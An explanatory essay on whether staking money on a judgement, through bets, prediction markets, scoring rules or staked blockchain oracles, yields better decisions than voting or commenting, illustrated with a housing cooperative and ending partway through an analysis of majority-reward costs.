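# Skin in the game: does staking a loss on a judgement make it better than a vote or a comment?

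## What it means to stake a loss on a judgement

Staking a loss on a judgement means putting up money, or something else of value, and forfeiting some or all of it if the judgement proves wrong. Betting is the oldest form. Since 1990 the economist Robin Hanson and others, recently including builders of blockchain systems, have proposed staking as a way for groups to make decisions. They argue that people judge more soundly when they stand to lose something by being wrong. In discussion and voting, the usual alternatives, people generally lose nothing directly if they are wrong.

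Suppose a housing cooperative with 200 members is considering spending $60,000 on solar panels, which the board expects to cut the building's electricity bill by a quarter within two years. The cooperative could ask for comments. Members would write what they think and why, others would reply, and the board would read it all and decide, with no rule for how much each comment counts. The cooperative could instead hold a vote, in which each member picks yes or no and a counting rule, usually a majority, decides the outcome. A member who guessed would count as much as one who read the installer's contract. A third option is to invite stakes. A member who expects the bill to fall by a quarter would put $50 on it, a doubter would put $50 on the other side, and the treasurer would hold the money. Two years later, somebody would check the bill and the winner would take both sums. In the meantime,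 the board could see which side had more money on it.

When there are many stakers, it is easier to let them trade. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) starts with a $5 bet on whether it will rain on Monday, then replaces it with a bank that sells a pair of coupons for $10. One coupon is worth $10 if it rains and the other is worth $10 if it does not. The bank takes no risk because it will pay out on exactly one of them. Holders then sell whichever coupon they do not want. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the traders together put the chance of rain at about 32%. This kind of market is called a prediction market. Some groups run their markets and votes on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies so that no single computer can alter it. A blockchain can also run programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, so the group does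 not need a treasurer.

Members answer slightly different questions when they vote, comment or bet. Whether to buy the panels depends on a forecast of the bill and on how much members care about the climate or the look of the roof, and only a bet on the bill can be settled. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto for a new form of government, Hanson therefore proposes that people vote on what they want and bet on which policy will deliver it. But if the cooperative turns the panels down, nobody will see the bill with panels, so the treasurer has to call the bets off and return the money.

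### Four things that go by one name

The everyday phrase for this is "skin in the game", and nobody has established where it comes from. Popik's *Skin in the Game*, a collection of early uses, reproduces the *Oxford English Dictionary* entry. The entry's first citation dates from 1976, and its editors could not tell whether "skin" stands for the speaker's body or money. Many people credit the investor Warren Buffett with the phrase, but his spokesman denied it when the columnist William Safire checked in 2006.

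Early uses of "skin in the game" differed in whether the stake depended on an outcome. In *Skin in the Game*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Baker (2008) found an analyst telling the *New York Times* in 1987 that an agreement put more "I.B.M. skin in the game", meaning technology, funding and staff. Five years later Ross Perot, then considering a run for president, wanted five dollars from each supporter so that they would have skin in the game too. IBM stood to gain or lose with its project, but Perot's supporters were not betting on anything, because their five dollars was spent whatever happened next.

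It helps to distinguish four things. The first is a stake in the outcome, meaning exposure to whatever the decision brings about. Cooperative members who pay a share of the electricity bill have this stake whether they speak up or never hear of the proposal. A manager who owns shares in the firm has one too. Such exposure is a reason to care how things go, but a much weaker reason to say truthfully what one expects. A member who sells solar panels also has a stake in the outcome, and it inclines them towards yes.

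In the strict sense, a stake is a bet on a statement, such as "the building's bill will fall by a quarter". The staker loses the stake if the statement turns out to be false. Someone with no other interest in the building can take the bet.

People can also be rewarded for their judgements without staking a loss. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) object to bankers and corporate managers who collect bonuses in good years but pay no "reverse bonuses" in bad ones, and they use a small model to show why this is a problem. Suppose a fund manager keeps a share of each year's gain and loses only the job after the first losing year. If the chance of a good year is p, the manager can expect p/(1 − p) paid years, which is 1.5 when p is 60% and nine when p is 90%. Expected pay is that number times the manager's share times the average gain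 in a good year, so it doesn't depend on the size of the loss that ends the run. A strategy that earns $1 million nine years in ten and loses $20 million in the tenth costs the clients $1.1 million a year on average, but the manager still profits from it.

A $5 prize for a correct answer and a $5 fine for a wrong one both make being right worth $5 more than being wrong. Experiments can test whether people respond more strongly to the fine.

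The remaining sense is loss of reputation. Taleb and Sandis count it as skin in the game, and give the example of a surgeon whose visible mistakes reduce later earnings. They say it fails when the harm arrives late, when nobody can trace the harm to a person, or when the person shifts the blame. Someone who signs a comment takes on some of this risk, unlike someone who casts a secret ballot. Hanson doubts that informal reputation does much to reward unpopular people who turn out to be right, except in the most experimental sciences, where feedback is quick and direct.

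### Taleb's thesis and Hanson's

The writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb turned the phrase into a doctrine in the 2018 book *Skin in the Game*. In a passage that Moros quotes in notes on the book, Taleb says that what counts is sharing the harm, and warns against treating the matter as "just an incentive problem" of sharing the benefits. Much of the argument is about fairness. Taleb's favourite precedent is the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb contrasts this with Robert Rubin of Citigroup, who by Taleb's account received $120 million over ten years and bore none of the bank's losses in the 2008 crisis.

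The other part concerns who remains in a position to decide. Taleb and Sandis point out that dangerous drivers tend to remove themselves from the road, and that an unskilled forecaster who has to bet will eventually go bankrupt. This can happen without anyone becoming wiser. In *Skin in the Game*, a recorded talk at Google about the book, Taleb (2019) says that systems learn by eliminating people. He adds that the verdict must come from contact with reality rather than from one's peers. His example is restaurant prizes, which journalists and other restaurateurs hand out and whose winners, he says, have mostly closed. That is an anecdote from a friend in the business, but the condition is awkward for any scheme in which the other participants decide who was right.

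Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary, though "perhaps not sufficient", and they acknowledge in a footnote that some chief executives take more risk because they have a lot of their own money in the firm. They support the rule with examples, moral philosophy and the model above, but they do not measure whether people exposed to a loss judge better. Most of their remedies are also stakes in the outcome. For example, the cook should eat the food, and those who vote for a war should face the draft. They come close to a stake on a statement only with forecasters, when they advise the public to ignore what a forecaster thinks and ask what is in the forecaster's portfolio.

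More than twenty years earlier, Hanson had proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims and that newspapers print the odds. Hanson's complaint was that academics earn publications and tenure for telling a good story, while the reviewers who judge them take no personal risk. There was a precedent from around 1651, when physicians shut out by the medical schools offered to divide 200 or 500 poor patients with the established doctors by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals. Each side was to deposit 300 florins.

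Others later took up the scientific half of the idea. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015) reports on a market that economists at the Stockholm School of Economics set up for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. Hanson extended the argument to public policy in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), where he contends that democracies often fail to pull together what people know and that speculative markets excel at it.

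### What a stake might change

Suppose the cooperative tries stakes and its forecasts improve. Several things could have caused the improvement, and some of them don't require anyone to lose money.

People who stake a loss on a judgement may have worked harder on it. Hanson imagines a market that gives a 5% chance that the neutrino, a subatomic particle, is heavier than a certain threshold. A laboratory sees this and spends about $300,000 over three years measuring the neutrino's mass. It quietly bets on the result before announcing it, and makes $400,000 on the bets. Without the market, it might never have made the measurement.

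They may also have been more honest about what they already believed. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1915 that the continents drift, Hanson supposes that some colleagues probably found the idea plausible but kept quiet for the sake of their careers. The chance to bet at long odds on a theory they half believed would have given them a reason to speak, and they wouldn't have needed to do more research first.

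Selection is the effect of a stake on who takes part. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that people who realise they lack the relevant expertise stay out of a betting market, while those who overrate themselves drop out once they have lost their money. The first group can stay out from the day the market opens, but driving out the second takes many bets, and a cooperative buys solar panels only once. People also stay out of markets because they are poor or cautious, which has little to do with how well they understand electricity bills.

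Finally, a stake may change how much weight each opinion gets. Votes count equally, whereas a $500 bet moves a price further than a $5 one, which is useful if confident people have good reason to be confident. Hanson imagines a food company that wants to hide evidence that peanut butter is deadly and has enough money to push the odds in its favor. Hanson argues that speculators would notice and bet against the company, as would some of its own employees, anonymously. That may be true, provided enough of them had money to bet.

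Effort and honesty change what a person says, while selection and weighting can change the result without changing anyone's opinion, because they affect only whose opinions count and how much. A group can get some of that effect by tracking members' accuracy and giving more weight to those who have been right before. So if a market beats a show of hands, that alone doesn't show that anyone thought harder.

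### What counts as a better judgement

"Better" is also ambiguous. It can mean accurate, when there is an answer to look up. For probabilities, it can mean calibrated. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. "Better" can also refer to how the decision turned out, which here means the cooperative's bills.

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which began in weather forecasting. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023) explains it by treating a 70% forecast of rain as two forecasts, 70% for rain and 30% for no rain. The score is the squared error of each, added together:

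- If it rains: (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18
- If it stays dry: (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2, and saying 50% every time scores 0.5. Another common version, described in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, squares only the error on the event itself, which halves every score. Even specialists find the scores hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* says that a score of 0.086 on the halved scale, the best on the institute's own leaderboard at the time, does not by itself show whether the forecasters were any good.

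Being well calibrated takes little skill by itself. If it rains on seven days in ten, a forecaster who says 70% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has an average score of 0.42, only a little better than the 0.5 for always saying 50%. A forecaster who could tell the wet days from the dry ones in advance would also be calibrated, and would score close to 0.

A score of 0.98 on one dry day also doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake, since a sound 70% forecast misses three times in ten. People find this hard to keep in mind. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment online with 692 people. Each read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The patient, or in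 some versions his physician, decided to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation had succeeded, and the rest that it had failed. The information available at the time of the decision was the same in both cases, yet participants rated the decision better after a success, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large gap. Even among those who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error.

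A stake is settled by the outcome, so people lose money through bad luck as well as carelessness. The member who put $50 on a well-founded 70% estimate will lose it three times in ten. Luck mostly cancels out over hundreds of bets, and the better judges come out ahead, but it does not cancel out over one purchase of solar panels. Taleb and Sandis, however, hold that bad luck is no excuse if the person could reasonably have foreseen it. Yet their own statistics give reason not to read much into a short record. Where rare disasters account for most of the harm, a long run of wins may only mean that the disaster has not happened yet, and reckless people stay solvent and keep betting until it does.

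## Theory: staking when the right answer will become known

The theoretical case for stakes starts from the claim that voters have almost no reason to find out which option is right. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argues that sensible people gather information only while the next piece is worth the time and money it takes, and even a free leaflet takes time to read. Voting for the better party gains the voter nothing unless that one vote decides the election. In a large electorate this is so unlikely that spending even a little time or money to find out which party is better isn't worthwhile, however much depends on the result. Most citizens therefore do best to rely on information that reaches them anyway, such as the newspaper at the barber's. Economists call this rational ignorance. Downs allows exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect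 a very close result, or want to persuade others or lobby the government.

### A vote and a bet on the same question

A larger cooperative, with 1,001 members, has to choose between a fixed-price and a variable-price electricity contract. A year later, published prices will show which was cheaper, whichever one it signed. The right choice is worth $100 to each member. A member who guesses has a 50% chance of picking it. Studying the contracts and the energy market takes $10 worth of time and raises the chance to 80%.

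One member's vote changes the result only if the other 1,000 split 500 to 500. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of that is about √(2/(1000π)), or 2.5%. Study is then worth 0.3 × 0.025 × $100, or about $0.76, to the member who does it, so a self-interested member won't spend $10 on it. Yet the same study is worth about $758 to all the members together. If everybody studied, the majority would almost certainly be right instead of right half the time, and each member would gain $50 for $10. Downs explains that members don't study because the benefit goes to everyone, including those who did nothing, so each prefers to leave the work to the rest.

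Now suppose a member can bet $50 at even odds on which contract will be cheaper. Someone who guesses breaks even on average, while someone who has studied wins four times in five and expects to make 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50 = $30, or $20 after the cost of the study. The payout depends on whether the member's own judgement is right, regardless of what the other thousand think.

The figure of 2.5% is close to the best case for voting. If each of the other members has a 55% chance of favouring the fixed price, the chance of a tie falls to about one in 6,000. *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012) describes this model, which treats voters as weighted coins, as the usual one. In national elections it can produce absurdly small numbers, and the statistician Andrew Gelman mocks estimates as low as 10⁻⁹⁰ in his post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*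 (2024). The problem is that the model treats the lean as known. A member who considers every lean from 0% to 100% equally likely should put the chance of a tie at one in 1,001. Study is then worth three cents, still far short of $10.

Gelman, in work with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan, raises the better objection that people may vote for the good of others. The chance that one vote decides the outcome shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit grows too. With a 2.5% chance of a tie, a member has enough reason to study if they value a dollar for a neighbour at just over one cent for themselves. With a chance of one in 1,001, they would have to value it at about 33 cents. The philosopher Barnett similarly argues that voting to change the outcome is often rational if the stakes and the chance of changing it are high enough. The case for expecting rational ignorance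 is therefore much weaker for mildly generous voters than for selfish ones.

### Cheering and believing

A voter who will almost certainly not decide the outcome also loses little by voting for something other than the best result. Brennan and Lomasky (1994), in *Democracy and Decision*, argue that fully rational voters won't consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer, because they vote to express something. Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, explains the idea with football fans, who cheer to show loyalty, not to win the match. In one of Brennan and Lomasky's examples, a majority votes for an honourable but ruinous war that no voter would choose if the decision were theirs alone.

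Caplan, an economist, finds it odd that such voters would privately admit that the war will be a disaster. He thinks they have more likely persuaded themselves that it will be short. He argues that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and indulge in them when being wrong costs little. If the better policy is worth D to a voter and the chance that their vote decides the outcome is p, believing the wrong thing costs them only p × D, which is at most $2.52 in the cooperative.

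Caplan's evidence is mostly historical. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, a quack who rejected genetics, and thousands of Soviet geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts. Marxist philosophers also objected to relativity and quantum mechanics. But when Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic project, asked its chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, about these objections, Kurchatov replied that there would be no bomb without those theories. Soon afterwards the authorities cancelled a conference meant to start a witch hunt in physics. Caplan thinks Stalin could live with bad harvests but wanted the bomb. Stalin had a stake in the outcome rather than a bet on it, but Caplan expects a bet to work in the same way. He says that when people are asked "Want to bet?", they quietly reconsider what they were sure of a minute earlier.

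A stake has to do something different under each of the three theories. It must give Downs's voter a reason to study, and Caplan's voter a reason to doubt a pleasant belief. An expressive voter already knows the answer and needs a reason to state it. A bet on the price of electricity could give members all three reasons, but only when they forecast the price. If the cooperative takes the bets and then holds an ordinary vote, members can ignore the odds and vote expressively as before.

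### Paying for an honest probability

An even-odds bet shows which side someone favours but not how strongly. The cooperative could pay people to state a probability, but the obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis by Eric Neyman, gives the example of a weather forecaster who states a probability p of rain and receives p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely expects 70 cents from saying 100% and only 58 cents from saying 70%. So anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not will claim to be certain of it.

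A squared penalty solves the problem. Suppose a member deposits S dollars and reports a probability r that the fixed price will be cheaper. The member loses S(1 − r)² if it is and Sr² if it isn't. If the member really believes the probability is p, the expected loss is:

- S × [p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = S × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the member does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Economists call any payment formula with this property a proper scoring rule, and this one is the Brier score expressed in money.

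Members can report honestly without studying the question, however. A member who hasn't studied reports 50% and expects to lose S × 0.25, while one who has studied reports 80% or 20% and expects to lose S × 0.16. Studying therefore saves 0.09 × S, so S has to exceed about $111 to cover the $10 cost of studying. With a deposit of $20, a thousand members would honestly report 50% without studying.

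A cruder rule gets more effort for the money. If the cooperative pays a prize for naming the right side and nothing otherwise, study raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so a prize of just over $33 is enough. The quadratic rule needed a gap of $111 between its highest and lowest payments. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) proves that when payments have a fixed ceiling and floor, a rule of this kind, which economists call V-shaped, is the best way to reward a single yes-or-no decision to make an effort. For a given outcome, its payments depend only on which side of the starting probability the report falls. This loses detail, because someone who is 55% sure is paid the same as someone who is 95% sure. However, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that quadratic and logarithmic rules are the best choice in some settings where the sponsor doesn't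 know what the forecaster could learn.

### Hanson's logarithmic market

A scoring rule pays each person separately, so a cooperative that used one with 1,001 members would pay many times over for the same information. In an ordinary betting market, nobody can bet until somebody takes the other side. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) combines scoring rules with betting markets. The sponsor posts a starting probability, which anyone may change at any time. Whoever changes it will receive what the scoring rule pays for their own report and hand over what it pays for the report they replaced.

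With the logarithmic rule, a report that gave probability r to what happened earns b × ln(r), plus a constant that cancels out. The sponsor sets the scale of the payments by choosing b. Suppose b is $100 and the market opens at 50% for the fixed price. Ruth, who has studied the contracts, raises it to 80%. Omar then lowers it to 70%.

| | Fixed price turns out cheaper | Variable price turns out cheaper |
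|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 50% to 80% | gains $47.00 | loses $91.63 |
| Omar, 80% to 70% | loses $13.35 | gains $40.55 |
| Sponsor | loses $33.65 | gains $51.08 |

If Ruth is right that the probability is 80%, her expected gain is $19.27, and moving the price to any other number would have given her a smaller one. The sponsor's result depends only on the first and last probabilities, because each reporter pays off the one before. Even ten thousand reports in between would cost the sponsor nothing extra. The sponsor loses the most if the last reporter is certain and right, and here that loss is $100 × ln 2, or $69.31. With m initially equally likely outcomes, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln m.

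In practice, traders buy coupons like those in Hanson's rain example, but worth $1 each. The price of a coupon for outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, where qᵢ is the number of coupons already sold for that outcome. A coupon's price rises as people buy it. Ruth's move amounts to buying about 139 coupons on the fixed price for $91.63, with the first costing 50 cents and the last 80 cents.

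Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call the choice of b "more art than science". With b at $10, anyone willing to risk $9.16 can push the price from 50% to 80%. With b at $1,000, the same move takes $916, so most members would barely shift the price. The sponsor also has to pay enough to get the study done. The first person to find out what Ruth knows can expect to earn 0.193 × b, so b must be at least $52 to cover the study's $10 cost, which exposes the sponsor to a loss of up to $36. A second member who did an equally good, independent study would then expect to earn only $6.58, because the price already reflects part of the news, so the cooperative gets only one study at that level of subsidy.

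Hanson prefers the logarithmic rule because a bet on one event given a second doesn't change the stated chance of the second. For example, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday leaves the stated chance of rain on Monday unchanged. Chen and Pennock listed Microsoft and Yahoo among the rule's users in 2010. In 2024, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* described market scoring rules as much studied but not common in practice, perhaps because the market doesn't get deeper as trading grows.

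The guarantee of honesty holds only for people who trade once. Chen and Pennock point out that someone who can trade again may first push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit by correcting it. Someone who can influence the decision itself has further reasons to distort the price.

### Somebody has to pay the winner

The $30 that a well-informed member expects to gain from a $50 bet has to come from whoever takes the other side. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) prove that nobody would take the other side if the traders have no other reason to trade, such as insurance, agree on how to interpret evidence, and all know that they are all rational. Under these conditions, the offer of a bet is evidence that the person offering it knows something that makes it a bad bet to accept.

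In their example, two people each hold a different clue about the answer. Going by their own clues, both think they have a two-in-three chance of winning a dollar from the other, so naive people would bet. But each can also work out which clues would make the other refuse. If the first person sees a certain clue, the second would accept only in a case where the first probably loses, so the first should refuse too. The second can reason in the same way. Once they have ruled out all such cases, the one that remains is an even bet. Anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down, so the useful information each person has never reaches a market.

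Many people do bet, because they enjoy it, want to hedge, or overrate themselves. A market can run on their losses, but its accuracy then depends on a supply of people who are wrong and willing to lose money. The alternative is to subsidize trading, as Hanson's market maker does. It loses money on average when traders bring it information, so even fully rational people can expect to gain by trading. In the cooperative, a $30 subsidy costs each member three cents, while following one member who is right 80% of the time, instead of guessing, is worth about $30,000 to the membership as a whole.

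With a sponsor, we can ask what the threat of loss adds. Suppose the cooperative pays one member a prize for the right answer and charges no fine for a wrong one. As before, the prize must be at least $33.33 to make study worthwhile. At that prize, a member who studies collects $26.67 on average, and one who guesses collects $16.67. Now suppose the cooperative instead pays $16.67 for a right answer and charges a $16.67 fine for a wrong one. The member who studies now receives $10 on average and the guesser nothing. The gap is still $10, so someone who cares only about the average payment has just as much reason to study. The fine therefore saves the sponsor money and gives people who know nothing less reason to take part. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) studies the general prize-only problem of finding the smallest payments that still motivate someone to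 acquire the information when no payment can be negative.

### Caution, wealth and waiting

So far we have assumed that people care only about their average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show what happens to the quadratic rule when people dislike risk. Suppose an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and receives $100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the probability she reports and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, which averages $81.25. Reporting 50% pays $75 for certain, and a cautious analyst may prefer that. Reports then bunch towards 50%, and the sponsor can't tell whether an analyst who reports a figure near 50% is unsure about the project or is avoiding risk.

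In theory, the sponsor can solve this problem by paying in lottery tickets. The score becomes the chance of winning a fixed $100 prize, so the honest report gives an 81.25% chance and the safe one 75%. Since the only possible results are $100 and nothing, even a very cautious analyst should choose the better chance. The sponsor must then trust people to understand a lottery whose odds are set by a formula. Without lotteries, Liu and Saona can design a rule for any known degree of caution, if caution takes a certain mathematical form. But a single rule that works for every degree of caution can reward little more than naming the more likely outcome.

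Other problems arise when people can avoid paying their full losses. Suppose a member makes the $50 bet but can walk away after losing $10. A guess now earns $20 on average, and the bet is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is better than one in six. Like the fund manager in Taleb and Sandis's model, this member keeps the gains and leaves most of the losses to others. Lawyers and economists call this limited liability. The obvious remedy is to collect the largest possible loss in advance, as the coupon shop does when Ruth hands over her $91.63. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) lists making sure that users can cover their bets as one of the main design problems.

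That remedy makes money matter more. A member with only $20 to spare can move the price from 50% to at most 59%, whatever they know. One response is to cap every stake at $20. Five members who agree can then move the price to 82% together. But the cap works only if nobody can open multiple accounts, and it also limits how much the person who knows most can stake.

Defenders of markets usually reply that money moves to people who deserve it, and it does, but slowly. Suppose a rich bettor who is right half the time starts with ten times as much money as a poorer one who is right 60% of the time. Both stake a tenth of their money on each even-odds bet. In a typical run, the poorer one takes about 115 bets to catch up. That is about four months in a market with one question a day, but more than a century in a cooperative that signs one contract a year. Voting has a similar problem. Downs argued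 that when information is costly, people who can pay to spread facts that favour their side have more influence than their one vote suggests.

Some questions take too long to settle for a stake to be worthwhile. If a question takes 20 years to settle and savings earn 5% a year, the $50 stake would have grown to about $133 in the bank. Even a bettor who is certain to win collects only $100, and so would do better not to bet. Investing the stakes until the question is settled removes much of this problem. No similar fix exists for questions that have no answer to look up, such as how good a film is, or whose answer nobody could collect on, such as human extinction, which is Chen and Pennock's example. For such questions, designers sometimes pay people for agreeing with one another, which creates quite different incentives.

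### When a plain vote is good enough

The case against voting assumed that members who don't study are right only half the time, but a vote does much better if they are right even slightly more often. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If the members of the cooperative are each right 51% of the time, a majority of the 1,001 is right about 74% of the time. At 52% the majority is right about 90% of the time, which beats one member who has studied and is right 80% of the time. At 55% it is almost never wrong. Nobody has to stake or study anything if reading Downs's free newspaper at the barber's makes each member slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

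Voting without stakes can also screen out some of the less informed, as stakes are expected to do. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models citizens who want the right result and may stay at home if they know little. In its simple examples, 50% to 60% of them vote, including some with below-average knowledge.

A voter's lack of influence is not always harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes that the defendant is guilty. The juror's vote matters only if the others split four to four, but in that case four competent people think the defendant is innocent, so perhaps the juror should vote to acquit. If all nine jurors reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all believed was guilty. In a large group, each voter's chance of deciding the outcome is so small that a mild preference for honesty outweighs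 such calculations, so the lack of influence that discourages voters from studying the question also makes it easy for them to vote sincerely.

The theorem fails when voters share a mistake. If each of 1,001 voters is right 48% of the time, the majority is right only about 10% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006), an essay previewing his book, Caplan says this is usual in economic policy because the public's errors lean the same way and don't cancel out. The theorem's assumption that voters judge independently is just as doubtful. Secret ballots stop them from copying one another, but they may all have read the same article. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more cautious version of the theorem, in which a very large group does only as well as its shared evidence. If the article everyone relies on misleads them one year in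 five, the vote will be wrong about one year in five, whether 1,001 people take part or a million.

Bettors read the same article, so it will move the price too. But a market pays more for correcting a mistake that everyone shares, whereas in a vote Ruth would have one vote against a thousand. When she moved the price from 50% to 80%, she expected to gain $19. If the article had already pushed the price down to 20%, she would expect to gain about $83 by moving it to 80%, provided her evidence still supported 80%.

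## Theory: staking when the majority decides what was right

A bet on next year's electricity price can be settled because somebody will publish the price. In many disputes, nobody will ever publish an answer. Suppose a roofer tells the cooperative that the job is finished, while some members say it falls short of the contract. The cooperative can still ask members to stake money on a verdict, but it needs another way to decide who loses.

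Designers of blockchain systems often let the majority decide what was right. Blockchain programs can't look up facts in the outside world, so they depend on oracles, services that supply facts such as an exchange rate or the winner of an election. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) describes a family of oracles in which people stake money on answers, share a reward if the answers match, and pay a penalty if they don't. A rule that pays people for ending up in the majority is a majority reward. It fails Taleb's test because the verdict comes from one's peers. The argument for it depends on an idea about how people coordinate.

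### Agreeing without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling came to the idea while driving across the United States with two friends. He recalls in Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005) that a police officer in San Antonio made him move the car while one friend was out buying food, and they lost each other for a while. The three then spent an afternoon working out, separately, where they would meet if they were separated again in another city. All of them chose the main post office.

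In the 1950s, Schelling asked Yale students where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two had no way to communicate. Many named the information desk at Grand Central Station, where students used to meet their dates. Later students almost never gave that answer. Grand Central had been what economists call a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect each other to choose it. It worked because of habits the students shared, and it stopped working when those habits changed.

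In *SchellingCoin*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied the idea to oracles. He imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. If an oracle pays people when their reports of the temperature in Berlin match, he expects the true temperature to stand out in the same way. Detectives question suspects separately for a similar reason, since suspects who tell the truth will give matching accounts without planning to.

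In the original design, everyone submits a number, the middle one becomes the official answer, and everyone in the middle half collects a reward. Nobody loses a stake. Three months later, Buterin (2014) added deposits in *Advanced Contract Programming Example*. In one example, a person who deposits 1,000,000 units of currency gains 90 for an answer near the middle and loses 30 for one further out. The rule is simpler for a vote between fixed options. In *Accord*, a paper on a staked court that Schuh is building, Schuh (2026) has voters gain a fixed share of their stake for siding with the majority and lose the same share for opposing it.

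Experiments give some reason for caution about focal points. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that players often coordinated on a conspicuous label when their payoffs were equal, but did so much less often when payoffs differed even slightly. In a cooperative, payoffs will differ if one member is the roofer's cousin and another has a leaking ceiling.

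### What the payment depends on

Suppose each member stakes $50 on whether the roof meets the contract, gains $5 for siding with the majority and loses $5 otherwise. The payment depends only on the votes, not on the roof's condition. If the roof is bad and everyone expects the others to say so, a member who calls it good loses $5 instead of gaining $5. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own vote. But if everyone expects the others to call the roof good, a member who tells the truth loses $5, so calling it good is also an equilibrium, as is voting for whichever option comes first on the ballot.

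This is hardest on the people who know most. Suppose Ruth has climbed onto the roof and is 90% sure the work is bad, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority, who have only looked from the street, will approve it. Voting to reject it loses her $1 on average, and voting to approve it earns her $1. In Hanson's market, by contrast, she expected to gain more when an article had misled everybody else.

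Buterin worried about a similar case, in which a currency has different prices on different exchanges and voters all settle on the price at the most popular one. If hackers then break into that exchange and its price collapses, voters may keep reporting that price because each expects the others to.

Schuh accepts that jurors do best by voting for the verdict they expect to win. He argues that on objective questions they will expect the true verdict to win if they believe the other jurors are better than chance at recognising it. That belief seems reasonable when the question is who won an election, which anyone can look up, but much less so when it is about a roof that only one member has inspected.

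### The price of an informed vote

A majority reward is also supposed to make people do the work. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall, two political scientists, calculate what this would cost in a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, an article for the research arm of a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects. ("Slashing" means that a program automatically confiscates part of a stake.)

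In their model, voters choose between options A and B, and everyone starts out believing that A is right with probability q, which is more than half. Studying costs k and reveals the right answer for certain. Voting itself costs c. Nobody cares which option wins, and nobody can see the votes until the end, since otherwise late voters would simply copy early ones. The project pays p to each designated voter who agrees with the majority of the others it has asked to study. If those others do study, a voter can expect:

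- p − c − k from studying and voting for the right option
- qp − c from skipping the work and voting for A

Studying is worthwhile only if p is at least k/(1 − q). When q is 60%, the project has to offer at least two and a half times the cost of the study, because a guess already wins 60% of the time.

Their example has five voters. The project wants three votes, two of them informed, and q is 60%.

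| Voter | Cost of voting | Cost of studying | Task | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $3 | Study and vote | $27.50 |
| 2 | $4 | $5 | Study and vote | $27.50 |
| 3 | $9 | $11 | Vote | $16.50 |
| 4 | $12 | $14 | None | $0 |
| 5 | $14 | $15 | None | $0 |

The project has to ask voters for their costs, and voters would exaggerate if their own answers set their pay. It therefore bases the pay of voters 1 and 2 on the next voter's study cost of $11, which gives $11/0.4 = $27.50 each. Voter 3 could claim a low study cost, join the informed group and guess, earning 0.6 × $27.50 = $16.50 on average. To prevent this, the project has to pay voter 3 $16.50 just for voting. The project pays $71.50 in total, while the voters' real costs are $23.

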